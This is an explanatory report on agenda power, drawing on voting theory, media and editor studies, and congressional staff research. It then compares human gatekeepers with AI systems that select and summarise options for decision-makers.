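# AI agenda power compared with that of existing human gatekeepers

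## What agenda power is

Agenda power is the influence someone gains over an outcome by deciding which issues, options or facts other people consider, and in what order and wording. The holder does not need to cast a vote or sign anything. A chief of staff who leaves one of four proposals out of a minister's folder cuts the minister's choice to three, and the minister may never learn of the fourth. Political scientists and economists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in legislatures, local government and the press. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of the same sorting and summarising. It is an open question how much of their influence is new and how much passes to them from people who already had it.

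A gatekeeper is a person, office or system with agenda power over what someone else sees or decides. Many gatekeepers are intermediaries, meaning that they work between a decision-maker and the underlying record. Staffers sort a legislator's mail, meetings and papers. Editors choose among incoming reports and decide which of them lead. Consultants gather evidence for a client and come back with a short list of options, and briefing writers condense a thick file into the page or two that an official reads before a meeting. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf the intermediary works and who formally decides. (Editors fit this scheme loosely, since they work for a publisher while the decisions they influence are mostly those of readers.)

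Busy principals need staff to select what they read. If a minister's office receives 200 papers a week and each takes twenty minutes to read, reading them all would take about 67 hours. Dismissing the staff would not end the selection, because the minister would then read whatever was on top of the pile.

Agenda power has four parts. Blocking power keeps an item from being considered, so the status quo stands. Proposal power lets its holder choose which options go forward. A gatekeeper may also set the order in which options are compared with each other, or select and word the facts. One person often holds several of these powers at once, but they work by different mechanisms and have different limits.

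### The order of votes

Order can settle an outcome even when every option gets its vote and every voter knows exactly what they want. Take a committee of three that must choose among options A, B and C:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

A beats B with the support of voters 1 and 3, and B beats C with the support of voters 1 and 2, but C beats A because voters 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option is a Condorcet winner, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines as an option that beats or ties with every other in pairwise contests. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in 1785, and the encyclopedia's entry *Arrow's Theorem* uses its usual name, the paradox of voting.

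A chair could now set the voting agenda, which *Complexities of Majority Voting* defines as a specified order in which the votes take place. The first vote is between two options, and the second is between the winner and the third option. The chair can choose from three orders.

| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if all vote sincerely | Result if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
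| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

With sincere voters, who back the option they prefer at each step, the option that enters last wins. A chair who wants C can put A against B in the first vote, where A defeats B, the only option that can beat C. Whoever orders the votes therefore picks the winner without changing any voter's mind.

Strategic voters look ahead. In the first row, voter 1 can see that if A wins the first round, C will win the final, which is voter 1's worst outcome. So voter 1 votes for B in the first round, against their own ranking, and B goes on to beat C. This spoils the chair's plan, but the chair still has power in this small example. The last column contains all three options, and a chair who wants C and expects strategic voting can bring in A last. With more options, strategic voting constrains the chair more. *Agendas and the Control of Political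 Outcomes*, a 1987 article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes a large theoretical literature in which the setter has near-dictatorial power over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. The article then argues that this literature had looked at only one type of agenda, in which amendments face each other in pairs. When it includes the other types that common parliamentary practice allows, agendas influence more outcomes, even with strategic voting.

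*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, fitting each to the status quo left by earlier votes. The setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default, even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to future proposals. The result depends on a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds where the space of possible policies is rich, as when a legislature divides money among many claimants.

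The chair's power over order has a limit. If voter 3 instead preferred C to B and B to A, option B would beat both of the others and, with sincere voters, would win in any order. A chair who dislikes B could stop it only by using a different part of agenda power, keeping B off the list, in which case C would beat A.

### Choosing the options, and keeping one back

The standard model of proposal power comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978). In the model, a setter, such as a school superintendent or a bureau, puts a budget to a local referendum. The setter wants as much spending as possible, and nobody else may put a rival proposal on the ballot, so voters can't hold out for something better. They can only vote Yes or No, and if they vote No, spending falls back to a level that the law fixes in advance.

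Suppose spending is measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The status quo is 30, the setter wants 100, and the median voter, with half of the electorate on either side, wants 50. Suppose also that voters dislike too much spending as much as too little, so only the distance from their ideal matters. The status quo is 20 below the median voter's ideal, so the median voter will accept any proposal from 30 to 70. The setter proposes 70 and it passes (Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a Yes). A proposal of 71 would fail because the median voter and everyone who wants less would vote No.

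If the status quo is 10, it is 40 below the median voter's ideal of 50, so that voter will accept as much as 90. In general, with a median ideal of *m* and a status quo of *q* below it, the setter obtains 2*m* − *q*, or their own ideal if that is lower. The setter gains more as the status quo gets worse for the median voter, because that voter will accept more to avoid it. If the status quo is already 50 or more, the setter gains nothing, since no majority will vote for an increase.

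In ordinary two-sided competition, rival proposals would push the result to 50. The setter's monopoly therefore raises spending by 20 points in the first case and 40 in the second. The median voter is as well off at 70 as at 30, despite having approved the budget in a free vote with full information. The whole gain from leaving the status quo goes to the setter and to voters who wanted more spending.

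The exact numbers depend on the assumption about distance. Romer and Rosenthal need only assume that each voter has a single best level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Under that weaker assumption, the figure is no longer 70 and the voter whose consent the setter must win need not be the median one, but the outcome still depends on the status quo. In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the department can get voters to approve. They also concluded that zero-base budgeting, which reformers favoured in the 1970s as a check on agencies, can strengthen an agency instead. Under this system, a programme's funding lapses unless the legislature renews it, so an agency whose programme most people would hate to lose can threaten them with zero funding.

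They thought researchers could test this in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6 percent a year. Two otherwise similar districts could face very different fallbacks for a reason no present-day superintendent controlled. If districts got the median voter's preferred budget, the 1916 figure shouldn't matter. Under the setter model, districts with a low base should spend more.

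So far the setter wanted a vote, but a gatekeeper who prefers the status quo can refuse to hold one, which leaves spending at 30. A set of study notes on Romer and Rosenthal gives the reasoning for a legislative committee that decides whether a bill reaches the floor, where any member may amend it. If floor amendments would bring the bill to 50, a committee whose ideal is 35 will block it, because 35 is 5 away from the status quo and 15 away from the floor's result. It does this even though it would like slightly more spending than 30. A committee with an ideal of 45 would let the bill out. If the first committee could also make a proposal that the floor had to accept or reject without amendment, it would propose 35, which would pass. The power to block and the power to propose can therefore have opposite effects, and a gatekeeper who can only block may prevent a change that nearly everyone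 wants.

The study of agenda power joins two traditions. The first is the work of Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who established decisions that never come to a vote as a subject of research. *Two Faces of Power* (1962) started from a dispute over who held power in American towns. Sociologists regularly found a small elite in charge, while political scientists regularly found power spread widely. The political scientists, Robert Dahl among them, had looked at who prevailed in open decisions. Bachrach and Baratz replied that this method misses the issues that never reach an open decision. Their second article, *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), defined nondecision-making as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

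The idea is hard to use because a proposal that someone quietly dropped, unlike a vote, often leaves no record. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept had never become a useful analytic tool and that it conflated covert control by somebody with a general bias in how an institution works, which no one in particular may have intended. That complaint seems right, and it matters for the comparison with machines, which may leave something out on somebody's instruction or without anyone having intended it.

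Bachrach and Baratz also warn against seeing agenda power everywhere. They borrowed the "rule of anticipated reactions" from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. If a president sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like, and Congress passes them all, the president appears to dominate Congress, but Congress may be dominating the president. Similarly, if a minister accepts every recommendation an aide makes, we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether the aide steers the minister or has learned what the minister wants to hear.

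Bachrach and Baratz define power more narrowly than this report does. For them, A has power over B only if B knows what A wants and complies for fear of a sanction. A minister who has never heard of the missing proposal isn't complying out of fear. Bachrach and Baratz would have called this case manipulation, which they treat as a kind of force because it leaves the subject no choice. Here it counts as agenda power whether or not anyone made a threat.

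### Selecting and wording the facts

The second tradition grew out of research on the press. In the autumn of 1968, during the US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked the voters to name the key issues regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over the same weeks they collected the newspapers, magazines and evening news broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news, and sorted both the coverage and the answers into 15 categories. Their 1972 paper, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, reported a correlation of .967 between the weight of the main issues in major news items and their weight in the voters' answers, and of .979 for minor items.

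Those startling figures are weaker evidence than they look. They compare voters as one group with the media as another, across a short list of issues, so they can't show that any particular reader took up a concern from any particular paper. Nor do they rule out that editors were following their readers, or that both were following the candidates and the war in Vietnam. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. But they argued that the town's concerns were unlikely to have shaped the coverage, because five of the nine outlets were national and none of the other four was based in Chapel Hill. They also checked whether voters with a favourite candidate were echoing the news about that candidate's party. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the voters' priorities were closer to those of the news as a whole than to those of the party's coverage.

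McCombs and Shaw also noted that a newspaper uses only about 15 percent of the material available on a given day, which gives a rough sense of how much selecting an editor does. Editors have little discretion over the biggest stories, since they share a sense of what counts as major news and draw on the same wire services. They have the most discretion over smaller stories.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how later work expanded from which issues people notice to which attributes of issues and candidates they notice. This brought the field close to the study of framing, which examines how the presentation of a subject, as in every paragraph of a briefing note, guides the way people understand it.

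In the referendum, the setter can also benefit from which facts voters hear. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know what a No vote will bring. If the median voter instead believes that a No leaves spending at 10, when it really leaves it at 30, they will approve 90. The setter gains another 20 points without changing the list of options, and the voter ends up 40 away from their ideal, when a No would have left them only 20 away. An account made up entirely of true sentences can cause this mistake if it describes the schools that might close but leaves out the reserve fund that would keep them open.

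Agenda power comes closest to persuasion on the merits here, but the two are different. A persuader argues for an option that the principal can see, and the principal can weigh the argument and reject it. Agenda power can change the decision while the principal's values stay the same. The three committee members kept their rankings throughout, while the winner changed from C to A to B. Bernard Cohen, whom McCombs and Shaw quote, wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but "is stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". The distinction is less clear for wording, because using a loaded adjective is both selection and argument. A workable test is whether the principal, with the same values, would have decided differently after seeing the full set of options and facts. If so, the gatekeeper's selection at least partly caused the decision. This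 test suits thought experiments better than field research, because usually nobody has the full set.

### Language models, developers and system prompts

A language model is a computer program that produces text a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. The developer, the company that trains the model, has it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjusts billions of numerical settings until the predictions are good. The developer then trains it further on sample answers and ratings of answers, so that it follows instructions such as a request to summarise a report. Many current systems can also search the web or an organisation's files before they write.

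When an AI model condenses a forty-point report into a half-page summary, its tendency to keep some points and drop others comes from its training as a whole, not from a rule that someone programmed. The developer may not know of this tendency until someone measures it. The same request can also produce a slightly different list the second time, because the model usually picks among several likely continuations with some randomness.

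The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use in an office, newsroom or product. Sometimes it is also the developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. More often, a ministry, publisher or software firm rents access to a model that someone else trained. Either the developer or the deployer can write a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. A publisher's system prompt might restrict answers to its own articles, and a ministry's might require every list of options to begin with the cheapest. Users generally don't see these instructions. The deployer often also decides which documents the system can search, and a memo outside that collection is unlikely to appear in the answer.

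When such a system replaces a briefing writer, one ordinary request can involve all four parts of agenda power. For example, an aide pastes in a long consultation document and asks for the three best options on a single page. The system includes three options, omits the others, puts one first and describes each in a sentence or two. The selection reflects the developer's training, the deployer's instructions and documents, and the aide's phrasing, but the minister who reads the page cannot see how much each contributed.

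## How much agenda power human gatekeepers have

Human intermediaries create similar uncertainty, since an aide's briefing may reflect the source documents, the aide's own politics or a recent call from a lobbyist. Researchers have mostly studied what intermediaries believe and what they leave out, but in a few cases someone deliberately changed what was passed on and observed the effects.

### Congressional staff

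In most offices of the US Congress, the chief of staff and the legislative director review what comes in from constituents, lobbyists and others, and use it to advise the member on how to vote. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed these aides by email in August 2016, and 101 aides in 91 offices replied, a response rate of 9.6 percent. The respondents resembled senior aides in general on most measures, although 54 percent worked for Democrats, compared with 43 percent in Congress as a whole.

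Each aide guessed what percentage of people in the member's district or state supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide, repeal of the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), a higher minimum wage and more spending on infrastructure. The researchers compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion. No poll covers every district well, so they used a national survey of around 50,000 people, modelled how the answers varied with people's characteristics and location, and weighted the results to match each district's population. For carbon limits, they used local estimates from an earlier project.

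The aides judged opinion in their districts poorly. Support for background checks ranged from 73 to 95 percent across the districts, yet 91 percent of aides underestimated it. On carbon limits, 78 percent underestimated support. Nearly all the Republican aides underestimated support for a higher minimum wage and for infrastructure spending, and Democratic aides tended to do the same by smaller amounts. The parties erred in opposite directions only on health care, where every Democratic aide underestimated support for repeal and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

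Columbia Magazine's *How Congress Misreads Public Opinion* gives the average sizes of these errors. Republican aides put support for the conservative position 20 to 49 percent too high, depending on the policy. Democratic aides put it 5 to 11 percent too high, except on health care, where they erred by 24 percent in the liberal direction. (These are apparently percentage points.)

Uncertainty in the polling can't explain errors of this size. The climate estimates fall within about 7 points of independent local polls, and 72 percent of the aides missed by more than that. Aides also don't seem to have been thinking only of their own party's voters, at least on carbon limits, where the researchers could check. The aides had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but those who had served longer guessed no better. Close elections made little difference. Republican aides in tight races did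 somewhat better on background checks, but those who expected to win by only two points were still off by about 43 points.

The aides' own opinions did affect how they judged their constituents. On every policy, supporters' errors differed from opponents', by 17 points for infrastructure and as much as 36 for gun checks. Psychologists call this egocentric bias, the habit of using one's own beliefs as a guide to other people's.

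Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions, environmental organisations and other mass-membership groups also had a less accurate picture of their constituents. So did aides to members who got a larger share of their campaign money from industries affected by the policies. Hertel-Fernandez told Columbia Magazine that good district figures are too expensive for offices to produce regularly, and that lobbyists know this and supply their own information. That is plausible, but a correlation can't show that the lobbying caused the errors. Most of the business groups in the survey were also conservative, so the data can't separate the two influences.

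Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues included two experiments in the survey to get better evidence about causes. One was a list experiment, a technique for asking about things people would rather not admit. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative and a union representative, and reported how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, without saying which. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to the member's campaign. The average was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, a difference that suggests about 45 percent of aides had gained a new perspective after talking to a donor.

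That figure is very imprecise. Its standard error is 27 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below zero to nearly 100 percent (two-tailed p = 0.098). The question also doesn't establish whether the money had any effect, since a donor may simply have had a good argument.

The other experiment asked aides to imagine that 2, 20 or 200 letters had arrived about a pending bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Companies increasingly organise such letter-writing, so the result suggests that an employer could change an aide's impression of opinion across the whole district. This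 is stronger evidence than the list experiment, though each group had only 17 to 36 aides and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance. Aides were also not significantly more likely to say that they would mention the employees' letters to the member.

None of this measures how often an aide changed a vote, and Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues say explicitly that they studied perceptions. Still, over 80 percent of the aides said that constituents' views weighed heavily in their advice, so a wrong picture of those views probably reached many members. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also cite a finding by Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan that members who exchange senior staff behave more alike than otherwise expected. But members tend to hire people who share their outlook, and some would have misjudged their constituents' views even without their aides.

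The direction of the aides' errors matters as much as their size for the comparison with AI. On four of the five policies, aides in both parties erred in the same direction. This is a common tilt, a lean in one direction repeated across many interactions, so it doesn't average out as random mistakes would.

### Editors

An editor's rejections are easier to study than an aide's, because editors used to reject stories on paper, which could be saved. In February 1949 David Manning White persuaded the wire editor of a morning newspaper in the American Midwest to spend a week saving every dispatch he didn't use. The editor, whom White called "Mr. Gates", chose the national and international news for the front page of a paper with a circulation of about 30,000. Each night, after finishing his pages, he spent up to two hours noting on the rejected dispatches why he had turned them down, if he could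 remember. White (1964), in *The "Gatekeeper"*, a reprint of the 1950 article, reports that Mr. Gates received around 12,000 column inches from three news agencies and printed 1,297, about a tenth.

Some of Mr. Gates's notes were openly prejudiced. In one he dismissed somebody as "too Red", and in another he rejected a story on the Townsend Plan, an old-age pension scheme he thought dubious. When White asked about his prejudices, he named President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer. He also mentioned a "publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", which he said he didn't help a lot. That week the American Cardinal Stritch criticised the news agencies' coverage of another cardinal's trial. All three agencies sent Mr. Gates the story, and he rejected it each time. White concluded that the selection of news is highly subjective.

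White's own tally supports a milder conclusion, since roughly two-thirds of the recorded reasons had more to do with filling a page than with the editor's politics. In about 910 notes, the editor cited lack of space, a later version on its way, distance from the paper's readers or a better account from another agency. In 423 others, the editor dismissed the event as not worth reporting, often because the story was dull or trivial. A story that could have made the front page at eight in the evening might not fit at eleven, so the order in which the agencies sent their stories also affected what readers saw.

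The agencies also influenced the mix of news. *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) cites a reanalysis in which McCombs and Shaw ranked seven kinds of news by how much the agencies sent and by how much Mr. Gates used. The correlation between the two rankings was .64, and it was .80 in a repeat study of the same man 17 years later. He may have been following the agencies, or he and their editors may have had the same idea of what counts as news.

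To separate these explanations, Whitney and Becker ran an experiment in May 1979 with 46 newspaper and television editors in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. Each editor chose 21 stories from each of two files, and each file held the opening paragraphs of 98 stories. One file had roughly the mix of categories that Mr. Gates used to receive, and the other had 14 stories in each category. A panel had rated the stories beforehand so that the two files were equally newsworthy within each category.

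| Kind of news | Usual mix: share of file | Usual mix: share of editors' picks | Equal mix: share of file | Equal mix: share of editors' picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 5.1% | 5.3% | 14.3% | 11.0% |
| Accidents and disasters | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.3% | 20.7% |
| Crime and vice | 11.2% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 17.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| National | 16.3% | 19.8% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
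| Political | 21.4% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 9.7% |
| International | 24.5% | 13.4% | 14.3% | 8.7% |

With the usual mix of news, the editors' picks closely matched the file's proportions except on international news (the correlation across the seven categories was .71). But the same editors gave politics 22 percent of their picks from one file and 10 percent from the other, and overall their choices from the two files were virtually unrelated. They probably had no fixed, shared idea of how much politics a newspaper needs. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms accept the agencies' proportions uncritically.

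The file with equal shares complicates that conclusion, because the editors did not reproduce its mix. Whitney and Becker had listed in advance the possibility that editors may follow the agencies' mix when it looks like an ordinary day's and depart from it when it doesn't. A correlation across only seven categories is also weak evidence. The editors did not agree on individual stories either. In the file with equal shares, only seven of the 98 stories appealed to at least half of them. Where they did adopt the agencies' proportions, they filled them with different stories. White reports a similar finding by Walter Gieber, who studied the wire editors of 16 Wisconsin dailies in 1956 and found that they were "passive" and made no truly critical examination of what came in.

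The evidence so far concerns what happens inside a newsroom. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) tested whether selecting a subject changes anything outside it. (Ariel White has no connection to the earlier study.) They spent nearly five years recruiting 48 American news outlets, most of them small, and 33 took part in the main experiment. In each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration, jobs or climate. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to be similar, then randomly chose which week the articles would appear. The journalists kept control of what they wrote.

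Across 35 such trials, the articles raised the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4 percent on the first day. Americans wrote 13,166 additional posts on average during the week. The paper's headline figure of 62.7 percent compares these extra posts with a single ordinary day's volume, but compared with the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4 percent. More people posted, Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, and the balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles conveyed.

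Because the researchers randomized the week of publication, this is much better evidence of causation than the Chapel Hill correlations. It shows that a few small outlets can put a subject on the national agenda for some days. It doesn't show what one editor can do alone, since the outlets published together, or whether any government acted. The researchers also limited the experiment to weeks they expected to be quiet. Larger outlets may have larger effects. After a *New York Times* story on fracking and drinking water, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day, but that comparison was informal and not randomized.

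### Consultants and copied bills

Political candidates often share a supplier of advice, as the Ohio editors shared a supplier of news, because a consulting firm usually works on several campaigns in the same election. *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants* reports that almost all competitive congressional candidates hire at least one firm. Consultants help them write advertisements, choose campaign themes and divide up the money. A firm with many clients gains experience far faster than any candidate can, so a candidate who has run twice can't easily tell which strategies the firm left out of its advice.

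Nyhan and Montgomery (2015), in *Connecting the Candidates*, tested whether campaigns with the same consultants come to resemble one another, whereas earlier research had generally treated each campaign as a separate case. They used federal records to map which campaigns for the House of Representatives shared consulting firms. Their statistical model allowed a campaign's strategy to depend on both its own circumstances and the strategies of the campaigns connected to it. Candidates who shared consultants ran more similar campaigns than their circumstances would predict.

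The most natural explanation is that firms carry strategies from one client to the next. But candidates who already want a certain kind of campaign may look for a firm known for it, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Either way, a reporter who saw twenty candidates adopt the same theme would be wrong to assume that each had independently judged it to work.

Trade associations and advocacy groups write model bills, which are complete draft laws that a state legislator can introduce with few changes. The best-known source is the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative organisation that brings legislators and companies together. *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a 2019 investigation by *USA Today*, the *Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity, used a computer program to compare nearly a million bills with known models. It found at least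 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were almost entirely copied from models, and more than 2,100 of these had become law.

This gives people outside the legislature proposal power. State legislators often have few staff, and a finished draft saves them work they may be unable to do. The investigation doesn't show how many of the 2,100 laws would have passed anyway in other words, because some legislators may have already wanted the law and used the model bill for convenience. But the count may be too low, because text matching misses copies that were reworded. Either way, legislators in different states, elected by different voters, were considering the same text written by the same people.

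### Writing the agenda and the options memo

The person who drafts a meeting's agenda can choose the questions put to a vote as well as their order. If people vote sincerely, an option that would beat every other one-on-one wins in any order when options are voted on in pairs, as in the three-person committee, but it can lose when a question groups several options on the same side.

Suppose 15 members of a club must decide whether to keep their old aircraft, replace them with the same model or replace them with a faster one. Seven members prefer the same model, then the old aircraft, then the faster model. Four prefer the old aircraft, then the same model, then the faster model. The last four prefer the faster model, then the old aircraft, then the same model. In head-to-head votes, keeping the old aircraft beats buying the same model by 8 to 7 and buying the faster model by 11 to 4.

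The drafter, who wants to replace the aircraft with the same model, begins with the question "Keep or replace?" If members vote for the side that contains their favourite, replacement wins by 11 to 4. They then vote on which model to buy, and the same model wins by 11 to 4. Another sensible-looking agenda would have begun with "Do we want the faster model?" The members would have said no by 11 to 4, then voted 8 to 7 to keep the aircraft they had.

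*Agenda Influence and Its Implications*, a 1977 article by Michael Levine and Charles Plott in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes how the two wrote the agenda for a real flying club's meeting to choose a new fleet. They designed the series of votes to lead members to the fleet that the two of them preferred, and the club chose it. This is unusually direct evidence of intention, since most people who design an agenda to win don't publish the design. But it comes from one meeting, which nobody can rerun with a different agenda.

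Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory experiments, reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They paid the members of small committees according to which option the committee chose, so they knew everyone's preferences in advance, and they designed agendas to produce particular results. The committees usually, but not always, chose the intended option. The technique works best when members answer each question as it comes. If they discuss their preferences first and find that most of them would rather keep the old aircraft, they can vote down the replacement at the start.

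A briefing writer can choose which alternatives to present alongside the favoured option. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his 1979 memoir *White House Years* that officials liked to give the president several options of which only one was real, usually the middle one. He jokingly gave the example of a choice between nuclear war, the present policy and surrender.

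A bad alternative helps the memo's author, as it helped the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's referendum, but the memo's author can also write the alternatives and make them as bad as the reader will tolerate. Kissinger's joke is weak evidence of how common this practice was, because he was competing with the departments he joked about and had considerable control himself over which papers reached Nixon. The trick is easier to catch than an omission, because a president can see that surrender is not a serious proposal and send the paper back.

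### What limited them

Mr. Gates could keep a story off his own front page, but people in town could still get it from nearby cities' newspapers or a local radio station. White doubted whether an editor could play down a story that these rivals were playing up. Mr. Gates's reach was also small. The next city had another editor with different dislikes, and readers there might well have seen Cardinal Stritch's complaint. Congressional aides have limited reach too, since each advises one member. Even the outlets that published together for King and colleagues' study had almost no effect on public discussion by the sixth day.

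There are also limits to how far editors can change readers' minds. For *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025), Anand, King and colleagues worked with Focus Online, which bills itself as Germany's largest news portal. About 15,000 visitors agreed to take part in four experiments, one each on crime, unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap. The researchers showed them a copy of the site containing either a true story or a false one, and questioned them straight afterwards, before telling them the truth. Crime in Germany had been falling, and 68.5 percent of readers who saw a true story about this answered correctly, compared with 35.2 percent of those who saw a false one.

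One short item made a difference of 33 points. It had no detectable effect on whether readers felt safe walking at night or wanted facial recognition cameras in public places, and the pattern was the same for the other three topics. The experiment compares true stories with false ones, so it doesn't directly test selection, and a single page may have less effect than years of daily reading. But it suggests that an editor can change what people believe the facts are much more than what they want done about them.

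Anand and colleagues also placed the same crime stories in the advertising space, under the name of a news site they had invented. The effect on readers' knowledge was still 24 points. Rivals therefore limit an editor's power even on the editor's own page, because anyone with enough money can buy ad space beside the news. It is doubtful whether this is a healthy check, because the buyer doesn't have to employ anyone to verify a story.

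Principals can also dismiss a gatekeeper who serves them badly. This is a real threat to congressional aides, because their careers depend on a reputation for loyalty and competence. It seems to work less well on consultants. Nyhan (2014), in the post *New NYT*, gives the example of John McLaughlin, pollster to the House majority leader Eric Cantor. McLaughlin missed the margin of Cantor's defeat in a 2014 primary by about 45 percentage points and lost no clients over it. According to *Parties and Electoral Performance in the Market for Political Consultants*, clients look only at wins and losses and ignore what a candidate's share of the vote could tell them about the firm. A consultant who narrowly loses a hopeless race may therefore look worse than one who narrowly wins a safe seat.

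The easiest remedy is to ask someone else. Members of Congress can turn to colleagues, think tanks and Congress's own research services, and a minister can call an outside expert. A second adviser helps most when that person has different sources and blind spots, but the principal often has no way to check this. A member of Congress in 2016 who distrusted an aide's figure on support for background checks could have asked the chief of staff in the office next door how many of that office's own voters supported them. If the survey's respondents were typical, there was about a nine in ten chance that this answer would also have been too low.

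## How to tell added power from transferred power

If a chatbot had given that member of Congress the same low figure, the member's picture of the voters would have been as false as the one the aide had already supplied. To find out what an AI system adds, we therefore need to compare the outcome with what the principal would have decided using their previous intermediary. If we compared it with the choice of someone who had read everything, we would attribute all the agenda power in the office to the AI, including the part that aides have always had.

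Transferred power is agenda power that has passed from a human intermediary to an AI system or whoever directs it. Added power is agenda power that no intermediary held before, either because the choice had no gatekeeper or because the decision-maker depended less on gatekeepers.

Suppose a minister would choose option A if she read the whole file, but her aide's briefing leads her to choose B. If an AI system replaces the aide and she still chooses B, the aide's power has been transferred to the AI. If she now chooses C, the replacement has changed the outcome, but this doesn't show that the AI has more power than the aide had, since a new aide with different views could have had the same effect. Measuring the difference in power requires looking at many decisions. If the aide's briefings led her to choose differently than she would have after reading the whole file in 10 decisions out of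 100, and the AI's briefings do so in 18, the added power is about 8 decisions per 100. If the AI's briefings do so in only 4, agenda power has shrunk.

Nobody can directly observe what a minister would choose after reading the full file, but an office could carry out part of the test. For a few months, the aide and the AI system would both brief every file, and a coin toss would decide which briefing the minister received. The office would then learn whether replacing the aide with the AI system changes decisions, but not how far either briefing departs from the file.

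The choice of baseline also matters. An aide in 2019 who wrote a briefing from the first page of search results already left some of the selection to a search engine, so an AI system that replaces this aide takes over power from both the aide and the search engine.

### Three ways an AI system enters a decision

An AI system may replace the intermediary, as when a minister's office stops paying for a briefing writer and has a language model condense the files. Much of the system's power is then likely to be transferred from the writer, because the briefing serves the same purpose as before. Some may be added if the minister treats the model's briefing differently from the writer's.

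In other offices the intermediary stays but works from AI output, as a congressional aide might with a chatbot. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in three fields including healthcare and finance, quotes one worker as saying, "The AI recommendation becomes the starting point." An aide who starts with three options from a chatbot can still add a fourth, but must first think of it or find it in the file.

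People may also use AI for choices that previously had no intermediary. A tenant who would have decided alone whether to accept a landlord's offer might now ask a chatbot which terms to worry about. If nobody selected the tenant's information before, all of the chatbot's agenda power is added rather than transferred.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a simple model of how much control passes to whoever prepares a decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but often chooses not to if the subordinate is much better informed and their aims are not too far apart.

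In the model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one is so bad that picking at random would be worse than doing nothing. The principal investigates and learns what every project would bring with probability *E*, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability *e*. There are three possible results:

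- With probability *E*, the principal is informed and picks her own favourite, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent is informed. He recommends his favourite and the principal accepts it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), neither is informed and nothing happens.

The agent has real authority only when he is informed and the principal is not, so his real authority is (1 − *E*)*e*. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

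| Who advises, and how the principal uses them | *E* | *e* | Agent's real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staffer, or an AI with the same values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| A better-informed AI, whose principal reads less | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| A staffer, whose principal checks the file with AI | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

An AI system that replaces the staffer without changing either probability has real authority of 0.30, all of it transferred from the staffer. In the second row, the AI's real authority is 0.72, of which 0.42 is added. Better information alone would have raised it from 0.30 to 0.45, and the other 0.27 comes from the principal reading less. In the third row, the principal uses AI to find what matters in the file, and the staffer's real authority falls to 0.12.

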